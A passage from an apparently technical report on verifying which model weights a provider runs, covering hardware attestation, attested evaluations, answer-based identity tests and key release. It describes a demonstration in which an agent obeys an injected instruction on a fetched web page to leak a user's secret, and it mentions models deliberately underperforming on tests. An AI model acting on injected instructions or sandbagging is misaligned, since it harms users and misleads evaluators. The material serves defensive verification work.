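Without step 4, the provider could attach a reassuring score to any model. The comparison is trivial, but it works only if the evaluator and the provider hashed the same bytes in the same way. Saving the same numbers in a different file format changes the digest, and splitting a model into 28 files instead of one may change it too. They therefore have to agree on a file format and a rule for combining the files.

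### Measuring weights after the machine has started

The launch measurement covers the memory that the hypervisor fills before the virtual machine starts, which is a poor place for hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran into this problem on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected virtual machines. Large files in the boot image can multiply the memory an enclave needs, so they passed the weights to the enclave after it had started. The launch measurement then covers a small loader program that checks the weights before loading them.

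A loader can tie an attestation to the model's weights in two ways. If the measured image contains the expected digest, the loader refuses every other file, and the verifier can tell from the launch measurement alone which weights can run. Each new model then needs a new reference value. Alternatively, the loader accepts any file, hashes it and puts the digest into the report data. One reference value then serves for every model, but the verifier has to check the digest. Schnabl and colleagues' serving environment falls between the two. It downloads the signed audit result from a public log, includes it in its first attestation, and shuts down if the weights that arrive later do not match. A customer can therefore know which model will answer before sending a prompt.

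Hashing is slow enough to affect system design. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to operations on large generative models. Its prototype spent about 27 seconds measuring a single exchange with a 15-gigabyte model, nearly all of it on the weights. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four minutes. Designers usually hash once and reuse the digest. *KNOX* (2026), a system for supervising AI agents, hashes once per run, and the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes once at startup.

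A Merkle tree reduces the hashing needed when only part of a model changes. The loader hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains. If a provider replaces one of 28 five-gigabyte files, the loader rehashes that file and recomputes about five short hashes, instead of reading all 140 gigabytes.

### Between the check and the use

Suppose the loader reads the weights from the provider's disk to compute D, then opens the file again to load the model. The provider controls the disk, so it can return the genuine bytes for the first read and a different model for the second. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The basic defence is to copy the file into protected memory, then hash that copy and load the model from it.

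Memory-mapping defeats this defence because a memory-mapped file stays on disk and the operating system fetches each part when the program needs it. The host can change any part before the next fetch. Memory-mapping saves memory, and popular machine-learning libraries do it by default for datasets. The same attack would let a provider swap hard test questions for easy ones after the harness had hashed the set.

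Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore measure each record at the moment of use. Records often arrive in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ every time. They use a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together modulo a large prime $q$:

$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is a record and $i$ is its position in the dataset. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and $q$ is 11, the product of the hashes is 105, which leaves remainder 6 in whatever order the records arrive. If the host replaces the record that hashes to 5 with one that hashes to 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Including the position stops the host from swapping two records. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime and takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, so a test that draws only some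 of the questions needs a Merkle tree instead.

Weights can also be altered on their way from the main processor to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel Labs, propose hashing them on the GPU in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, so that the chip checks the copy it will compute with and no later transfer remains to attack. They say a main processor takes several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, and they claim a latency below one millisecond per gigabyte for their approach. That would mean hashing more than a terabyte per second, roughly the full memory bandwidth they give for a GPU, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

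The bank also can't use their design as evidence yet, because the hardware doesn't attest the GPU's hash. In their comparison of present and future hardware, faster hashing is available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification must wait for TDX Connect, an Intel feature that extends a virtual machine's protection to devices such as GPUs.

PAL\*M protects the weights during transfer with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. The weights are then protected on both sides and in between, but the digest still describes the copy that the loader read. Serving software that can load a second model later has to hash that model too and withdraw the first digest. Hashing in GPU memory would reduce the overhead of these repeated checks, but serving programs may rearrange or round the weights as they load them. The hash of GPU memory then no longer equals D,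 and the verifier needs a separate reference value for the loaded form.

### Running the test inside a protected environment

When an evaluator signs a score, the bank has to trust the evaluator's staff and computers. If the test runs inside a TEE, the hardware can sign a statement that a particular harness, applied to particular questions and weights, produced R. The bank then has to trust the evaluator only to have chosen a good test.

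PAL\*M runs on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. Someone requests an operation and supplies a challenge, and the untrusted host saves the inputs to disk. The protected virtual machine reads and measures the inputs, runs the operation on the processor and GPU, and measures the outputs. It puts the name of the operation, the challenge and all the measurements into the report data, with a token from the GPU if the operation used one, and the hardware signs. For an evaluation, the measurements are

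$$h(\text{model}),\quad h(\text{tokenizer}),\quad h(\text{test set}),\quad h(\text{score})$$

where the tokenizer is the component that splits text into the units the model processes. This definition has no separate entry for the prompt template or the sampling settings, so the measured software has to fix them or the operation has to name them.

The system also produces proofs for preparing a dataset, computing statistics about it, training a model, fine-tuning it, quantising it (rounding the weights to fewer bits), and generating a single answer or a whole conversation. Verifiers can chain a proof that fine-tuning turned model X into model Y with a proof that Y gave a certain answer, which lets them trace the answer back to X and the fine-tuning data.

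The people who later rely on such a proof are usually absent when the provider makes it, so they cannot send a nonce. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead. A provider that requests its own evaluation could then postdate that evaluation, unless the challenge must be a signed epoch marker.

Schnabl and colleagues cover both halves of message A in three steps:

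1. If the model is too large for the test environment, an enclave quantises it and signs the digests of the original and of the smaller version.
2. A second enclave receives the encrypted model from the provider and the encrypted questions and harness from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox and publishes R, signed together with the digests of the model, harness and questions.
3. A serving enclave loads the model, checks its digest against the published result, and returns each answer with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

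The auditor never receives the weights, and the provider never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. The published protocols leave out replay prevention and key rotation, so a real deployment has to add the nonces and channel binding that the bank needs.

In August 2026, Google announced a test of this arrangement on a commercial model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running confidential benchmarks against the model in a protected environment on Google's own cloud, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from reserved sets belonging to the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes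 benchmarks. Both accounts come from participants. Google's announcement covers the evaluation half of message A, but it doesn't mention any way for customers to check that the model answering them uses the tested weights.

There is no common format for linking a capability claim to evidence of which model is running. *Cove*, a paper on audits among parties that distrust one another, notes that existing TEE designs build a custom protocol for each audit scheme and set up the chain of trust again each time. A bank with three providers might have to implement the link in three different ways.

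### What attested evaluation costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads below 11% for common operations, though some figures in their tables are slightly higher. They calculate overhead by dividing the added time by the total time with attestation. The figures are higher when the added time is divided by the time without attestation, which is how most readers understand overhead. The table shows both measures for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

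| Operation | Without measurement | With PAL\*M | Reported overhead | Increase over the original time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Quantisation | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Conversation of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |
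| Proof for a single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The single prompt takes three times as long because the system hashes the whole model for one answer. In the conversation, the same hashing time, about 27 seconds, is spread over 50 prompts. A server that hashes only at startup spreads it over every customer until it restarts. The baseline also ran inside TDX, so these figures exclude the overhead of the protected environment.

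Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol's logic. Their model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit and doesn't cover a host that reassigns the GPU. They leave side channels and physical attacks out of scope.

Schnabl and colleagues had no GPU inside the enclave, which made their prototype far more expensive. They ran 500 prompts per benchmark on a version of Llama-3.1-8B rounded to four bits. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on an ordinary machine with as many processor cores, and $0.12 on a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits and produced 202 tokens a second. They say in their introduction that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by these prices that is the ratio for the ordinary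 machine, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expected a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to around five times. The eight-minute MMLU runs on PAL\*M suggest that it can be much lower.

### The same weights in a different system

D covers only one component of the system a customer uses. Changes to several other components can alter the system's behavior without changing D.

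| Component | What it can change | How evidence can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds behaviour that the tested model lacked | Hash the base model and adapter together |
| Quantisation | Lowers accuracy, perhaps unevenly across tasks | Digest of the rounded file, with a signed record of the conversion |
| System prompt | Instructs the model before each conversation | Digest in the measured configuration or in each signed answer |
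| Tools | Lets the model search, run code or act | Digests of the tool definitions and of the program that calls them |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, length of answers, number of attempts | Startup options, or a record for each request |
| Serving software | Filters, and the format in which the model receives text | Measurement of the software image |

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the weights digest covers both the base model and its adapter, and the proof for each answer includes the system prompt. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) attests each program's image, startup command and mounts (the storage it can open). The startup command matters because it can make some serving programs quantise the weights, rounding them as they load. The weights file then still has digest D, but the model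 that runs is less precise.

A conversion record proves which full model a quantised model came from. Schnabl and colleagues intend theirs to let a provider deploy the full model while others accept the test of the quantised version as a valid approximation. In their own measurements, the four-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in context size. The approximation can be falsely reassuring when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. The weaker quantised version may fail a task that the full model would pass, so only a test of the full model shows what it can do.

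Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the same approach to a model that judges funding applications. Before any scoring, the funding agency signs a reference manifest with the digests of the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and serving software, and publishes it in a tamper-evident log. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle that contains the model's output, a trusted timestamp, and the environment's measurement and attestation. The bundle also contains hashes of the submitted file, a cleaned version of its text, the model's full input and the output. An appeals body can use the bundle to check that the declared model applied the declared rubric to the submitted file, and that nobody edited the scores afterwards.

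The cleaning step removes hidden instructions to the model, and it runs outside the TEE. A program that also dropped an inconvenient paragraph would still produce valid hashes, so the appeals body has to repeat the cleaning and compare the results. Bicakci proposes the design without measuring a prototype, and acknowledges that an agency maintaining its own manifest has a conflict of interest. Capability evaluations face the same issue when another model grades the answers. The evaluation statement should then include the grading model's digest, rubric and prompt, because a lenient grader can change R as much as a different set of weights can.

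*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) recommends committing to the weights and the serving configuration together, so that any change produces a different attestation report. The drawback is that after a security patch or a reworded greeting in the system prompt, the running system would no longer match the one that was tested. The bank's policy could, for instance, allow listed software updates and shorter answers but require a new test for a new adapter or a code-running tool. To apply such a policy, the verifier needs the digest of each component, because a single combined digest shows only that something changed.

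An attestation can identify an agent's search tool but not the content the tool will retrieve, and that content can change what the agent does. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page that the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent obeyed, even though its weights, prompt and tools were all the declared ones.

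### What a signed score proves

A signature makes a score hard to alter. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the hardware signed the hash of an agent's recorded outcome together with a fresh nonce. The check failed when the researchers substituted a different outcome. The paper also warns that a model may answer differently each time, so the signature connects one outcome to one attested state without showing that no other outcome was possible.

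A provider can repeat a test and publish only the run it prefers. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 500 hacking tasks independently with probability 4%. The score of one run has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, and the lowest of 20 runs will typically be around 2.4%. The provider could publish that run with a valid hardware signature. Chantasantitam and colleagues recognise the problem for single answers and suggest nonces that expire, or proofs that cover a whole conversation. For evaluations, the auditor can register each run in a public log before it starts, so that others can see if its result was never published.

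The evaluation may also understate what the model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, worked examples, tools, more attempts or extra training. Schnabl and colleagues measured 58.9% on MMLU for their 16-bit model with no worked examples, against a published 66.7% with five. They attribute the difference to prompting, so an evaluator could sign either score for the same weights.

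A test can also understate ability because the model intentionally underperforms, a problem Schnabl and colleagues mention. Attestation does not protect against this, because the hardware signs whatever score the model gets. Keeping the questions secret prevents the provider from training on them, but a model may still recognise from their style that it is being tested.

How much elicitation the bank needs depends on the claim. If the bank wants to know how the deployed service behaves, the evaluator should test with the service's system prompt and safeguards. A regulator worried about stolen weights needs a test with the safeguards removed and extra training added, since a thief could do both. The two evaluations can give very different results for the same D. The settings in the evaluation statement should therefore include which safeguards were active and how much effort went into elicitation,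 including the number of attempts, the tools and any fine-tuning.

### How long the claim should stand

The age formula for a digest covers only the chance that someone has replaced the weights. A capability claim can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because people find better ways to use the model.

Findings that a model lacks a capability need an expiry date, unlike findings that it has one. If a model once wrote a working attack, it can write one under the same conditions for as long as its weights exist. A failure to write one shows only that the methods used at the time did not succeed.

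One way to choose the date is to ask how quickly better elicitation would use up the margin. If the policy allows success rates up to $\theta$, the test found $R$, and better methods raise the score of unchanged weights by $g$ points a month, the claim should stand for at most

$$\frac{\theta - R}{g}$$

months. With a limit of 30%, a result of 12% and an assumed gain of two points a month, that is nine months. An evaluator can estimate $g$ by running current methods on older models whose earlier scores it has kept. The estimate will be rough, and a single new technique could use up the whole margin in a week. A claim should therefore also lapse after specified events, such as the publication of a method that sharply raises scores on similar models, or the addition of a tool that the evaluator did not test.

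Checks should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. A bank choosing a model to summarise contracts could accept a year-old result with a wide margin. Someone relying on a claim that a model cannot help build weapons has reason to ask for a new test every few months, and to treat a result close to the limit as a failure from the start.

If the evaluator withdraws a claim early, its signature on the old statement remains valid, so the bank has to learn of the withdrawal separately. If the evaluator publishes withdrawals in a log, a provider that passes log entries on to its customers could show them an outdated copy. Shiina and colleagues solve the same problem for a different kind of log. The reader sends a nonce, and the log service signs it together with the number of the latest entry, so the reader can tell whether any entries are missing. With this approach, the bank would send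 one nonce to the serving machine to check what is running and another to the evaluator's log to check that the claim still stands.

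## Testing a model by its answers

If the provider offers no hardware evidence, the bank can judge the model only by its answers. It sends prompts that the provider could not have predicted and compares the answers with those of a copy known to run D. These prompts serve the same purpose as the nonce. They must also look like ordinary traffic, or the provider can recognise them and treat them differently.

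Asking the model what it is does not help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models named their family and developer but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity often made them misstate even their family.

### Comparing samples of answers

Models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same model gives many different answers to the same prompt. The verifier therefore has to compare two collections of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the provider.

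Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then average this similarity within and between the collections:

$$\text{distance} = \overline{k}_{\text{trusted, trusted}} + \overline{k}_{\text{provider, provider}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{trusted, provider}}$$

If both collections of answers come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. The verifier can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the collections a thousand times and recalculating the distance each time.

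With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected alterations such as quantisation and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. False alarms at a 5% rate would account for only one or two of these.

Quantised models are harder to detect than entirely different ones. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to separate the answers of quantised and original models, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Benchmarks don't help much either, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% after rounding to eight bits. When Cai and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to smaller models, it detected eight-bit versions less than 20% of the time.

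### A worked example

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler prompts, which ask the model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models have favourites, and these differ between models. Suppose the bank asks a trusted copy and the provider's model to pick A, B or C, 50 times each:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 30 | 15 | 5 |
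| Provider | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Expected in each row if the models are the same | 24 | 17.5 | 8.5 |

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The two rows contribute equally, so

$$\chi^2 = 2\left(\frac{6^2}{24} + \frac{2.5^2}{17.5} + \frac{3.5^2}{8.5}\right) \approx 6.60$$

For three possible answers, the probability that a single model would produce a value this large is $p = e^{-6.60/2} \approx 0.037$. That is below the usual 5% limit, but the bank should use several prompts in case some of them do not distinguish the two models. Miao and colleagues combine the results of $J$ prompts as follows:

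$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right] \qquad\qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

If four other prompts each give $p = 0.5$, they add nothing to the sum, and the combined $p$ is 0.17. The bank then has no grounds to accuse the provider. With twice as many answers in the same proportions, the first prompt gives $p \approx 0.0014$ and the combined value is about 0.007, which is strong evidence of a difference.

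Miao and colleagues tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. Each audit used five prompts with 50 answers each. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the audits were correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Before the first audit, the verifier has to collect 5,000 answers from a trusted source, which costs up to 96 cents.

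The benchmark contains different models rather than quantised versions of one model, so these results do not contradict Cai and colleagues' findings. The test is also sensitive to settings. When the researchers added an instruction, such as one to answer in lower case, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits even though the model had not changed. A failed test may therefore result from a different system prompt rather than different weights.

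The bank also has to account for repeated testing. With a 5% false-alarm rate and weekly audits, it would wrongly accuse an honest provider between two and three times a year on average.

### Detecting changes with one token

Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. They contain much more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this to obtain an average log probability for each candidate token. They then compare two periods by averaging the absolute differences:

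$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. In the researchers' tests, this comparison could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

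The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The providers they asked about earlier suspected changes either did not reply or declined to give details, so the true number is unknown. The method is also unavailable for most services, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

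*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no log probabilities. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but on these prompts small numerical variations make its answer alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

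If $k$ tokens are equally likely and the verifier takes $n_1$ answers before and $n_2$ answers after a possible change, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens, 50 earlier answers and three later ones, an unchanged model has about a 25% chance of appearing to have changed, because its three later answers often happen to be the same. Ten later answers reduce that chance to 0.2%. The researchers used three answers but averaged over up to five prompts, and in live monitoring they reported only changes that lasted at least four days.

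They found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a model with 14 billion parameters.

Both methods normally compare a service with its own past, so they would not detect a provider that had run a cheaper model from the start. To test the claim about D, the bank must collect its first set of answers from a trusted copy of the model. If that copy runs on different hardware from the provider's, the resulting differences in answers can look like differences in the model.

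### Planted fingerprints

A developer can prepare for later checks by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. An ordinary model would almost never give that reply, so one question can provide strong evidence. Miao and colleagues point out that this method requires the model owner's cooperation, so an outside auditor cannot add such a fingerprint to a model already in use.

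Training the model on the fingerprint changes the weights and therefore D, so the developer has to add the fingerprint before the evaluation. A fine-tuned copy may keep the fingerprint, in which case the reply shows where the model came from but not that its weights match D. Each phrase is best used only once, because after the provider has seen it, a simple filter can return the expected reply whatever model is running.

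### Why honest copies disagree

If the bank had its own copy of D and repeated a prompt at temperature zero, its text might not match the service's exactly. Cai and colleagues tried this with two models and 100 prompts, and no service's answers ever matched their local ones exactly.

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each addition rounds back to 100, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Different graphics processors and software libraries also use different orders.

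The differences are usually in the last digits, but they can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer may be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. Special software can make the results identical on fixed hardware, but providers use different processors and software. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences.

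### Recomputing an answer

A verifier who holds the weights can check an answer without generating it again, by running the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass. This gives the model's predictions at every position. Each prediction is based on the provider's text up to that point, not on the verifier's own choices, so a disagreement over one token does not carry over to later ones.

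Karvonen and colleagues also remove most of the randomness of sampling. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so the verifier can reproduce it from the same seed. For each position the method, Token-DiFR, calculates

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

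where $v$ is the verifier's token, $c$ is the provider's token, $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature. If the totals are 6.02 and 6.01, rounding could explain why the provider chose a different token. If they are 6.0 and 3.2, it probably could not. The customer should choose the seed, because a provider that could choose it might try many seeds until one gave the answer it wanted.

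In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties. For the rest, the verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a four-bit model from the original almost perfectly. Rounding only the model's stored intermediate results to eight bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider does not let customers set a seed, the verifier can use prompts at temperature zero instead.

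Without a shared seed, a verifier can check only how probable the answers were under the claimed model. A provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average probability looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tested this, the probability check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The provider can also send part of the model's internal state. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but only 91.5% of all 4,096. The provider encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes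 instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full internal state of 32 tokens.

Such checks can need considerable tolerance. For models that use 16-bit numbers, TOPLOC's verifier accepts up to 38 wrong exponents among the 128 values, along with small differences in the remaining digits. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changed models, prompts and precision without error. Karvonen and colleagues reply that its fixed limits miss small changes such as quantisation. In their experiments, a classifier calibrated for each model detected four-bit quantisation from the same values within a few tokens, which suggests that the problem is the limits rather than the recorded values.

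Karvonen and colleagues' own method for internal states, Activation-DiFR, compresses them with a random projection. It detected four-bit quantisation from two tokens. Neither method shows how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text once through the real model, and submit that model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues say this would cost as much as honest service, but they also say that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A cheating provider could benefit from that speed as much as the verifier does.

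### How a cheat can hide within the tolerance

The verifier sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest systems differ. The more kinds of hardware and software it accepts, the further a dishonest provider can deviate without being detected. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Token-DiFR's standard score could reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and verifier used the same kind of processor, but not when the verifier accepted two kinds.

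In the same study, an honest version of the Qwen model running on a different software library disagreed with the reference about as much as the version with eight-bit intermediate results did. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of the main comparison. A verifier that accepted that library would also have to accept eight-bit results, so the bank has to decide beforehand which differences count as cheating.

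A provider that stays within the tolerance can still save money or alter a few answers. When the claim is that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, a few altered answers may matter more than a small loss of quality. A little extra training might change the answers that evaluation E examined while leaving almost every ordinary answer the same, so recomputing ordinary conversations would reveal little about the change.

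### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem of tolerance. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced this output from this prompt. The bank needs neither the weights nor a TEE. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation.

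Creating the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The largest model for which they or Ong and colleagues cite figures has 13 billion parameters. Both groups cite times of 986 and 803 seconds for that model with zkLLM, a 2024 system, but they disagree about what the times measure. Ong and colleagues write that the provider needs 986 seconds to create a proof and the customer needs 803 seconds to check it, while Karvonen and colleagues write that the commitment takes 986 seconds and the proof 803 seconds. The second description is more plausible, because the proof is supposed to be quick to check and 803 seconds is about 13 minutes.

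Ong and colleagues estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days to prove, but they multiply the full 986 seconds by 2,000, and a provider needs to commit to its weights only once. At the remaining 803 seconds per token, the answer would still take more than 18 days to prove, unless one proof can cover many tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 397 billion parameters would need almost seven hours for each pass. Newer systems may be faster than these figures from 2024 and 2025, but they would have to be enormously faster to keep up with a conversation.

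Most of these systems also require the provider to rewrite the model as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Ong and colleagues say that this lowers the model's quality. The evaluator would then have to test the rewritten version and sign the commitment to that version, because results for the original weights might not apply to it.

### Forwarding the test prompts

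A provider can pass every statistical test by recognising the test prompts. Fifty requests to choose a letter are easy to spot, and so are questions from a published benchmark. The provider's front end sends suspected tests to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. This costs little because tests make up a tiny share of the traffic. Miao and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

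The front end does not need to recognise every test. If it forwards a share $r$ of them, the verifier receives answers from the mixture

$$r\,P_{\text{real}} + (1 - r)\,P_{\text{cheap}}$$

Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a substitution no more often than by chance. A front end that recognised 80% of the tests could therefore serve the eight-bit model to every real customer with little risk of detection. Mixing in a completely different model is easier to detect. In Miao and colleagues' simulations of an even mixture, their method estimated the cheaper model's share to within about six percentage points from 250 answers. But this is the share among the test prompts, and the share among other customers' prompts may be much higher.

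The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by writing new prompts that resemble its normal work and sending them from its usual accounts at ordinary times. This adds work to each audit, because a trusted copy has to answer the new prompts too. Miao and colleagues' method saves most of its work by reusing the same five prompts, which are the easiest to recognise.

Recomputation offers a better defence because the verifier can choose what to check after the provider has answered. The bank stores its real conversations and later gives a random selection to someone who holds the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, describes this approach in use. Validators used TOPLOC to check answers up to 100 times faster than the other machines produced them, and could check only a random sample. Machines earned rewards for valid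 work and penalties for invalid work, and did not know which answers the validators would check.

If the bank checks 1% of its conversations and a single check is enough to expose a substitute, the probability that 500 substituted answers all escape detection is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Detecting small changes such as quantisation takes more tokens. The checker also needs the full system prompt and sees the bank's confidential conversations. Anyone can run the check on a model with published weights, but for a private model the bank has to rely on the developer or an auditor with access to the weights.

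### Identical copies

None of these methods identifies an instance. Two copies of D give the same range of answers, so a provider can send each prompt to a different machine without any test revealing it. Zhang and colleagues, cited in Chauvin and colleagues' study of log probabilities, used small numerical differences to recognise the hardware and software a model was running on. That can distinguish types of system, but not two servers of the same type.

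A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this either, since any machine with the weights can create one. It also doesn't rule out a relay, because it contains no information about the bank's connection unless the protocol adds it.

For message B, the key broker cannot use these tests at all, because the virtual machine has no model to question yet.

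## Releasing model weights on request

To judge message B, the key broker has only the machine's evidence. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key $k$, and the broker stores $k$ encrypted under a master key $K$:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(k,\ \text{weights}) \qquad\qquad w = \mathrm{Enc}(K,\ k)$$

The provider stores the large file $C$ on its disks, and anyone who copies $C$ but lacks $k$ learns nothing about the weights. The broker stores the short string $w$ in its database. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but someone still has to decide which machines receive $k$.

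### A complete exchange

1. The virtual machine starts, generates a transport key pair ($sk$ private, $pk$ public) in protected memory, and asks the broker for the key to the weights with digest D.
2. The broker returns a nonce $N$, records that it belongs to a request for D, and will accept it only once.
3. The machine computes $r_B$, the labelled hash of $N$, $pk$ and D, with the hash of its GPU reports added to the input. It places $r_B$ in the report data, and the hardware signs the evidence.
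4. The broker checks the evidence, and then whether anyone has authorised the request.
5. The broker decrypts $w$ and returns $c = \mathrm{Seal}(pk,\ k)$, which only the holder of $sk$ can open.
6. The machine recovers $k$, decrypts the weights, and confirms that their digest is D before it serves anything.

If the signed data did not include D, an operator could change a request for a cheap model into a request for an expensive one that the broker also allows the same image to run. If the broker sent $k$ over an ordinary encrypted connection instead of sealing it to $pk$, a front server that terminated the connection could read $k$. Without the last check, an attacker posing as the broker could supply its own key and file, and the machine would serve the attacker's model. This check works only if the machine takes D from its measured image or from a document that the developer signed, because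 otherwise the host could supply a false D too.

Most of the security depends on step 4. A sensible order for the broker's checks is:

| | Check | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nonce is still open, and the broker marks it as used | Send the same evidence twice |
| 2 | The certificates lead to a trusted root, and nobody has revoked them | Sign with a home-made key, or with one the chip maker has withdrawn |
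| 3 | The hardware's signature is valid | Edit any field in the evidence |
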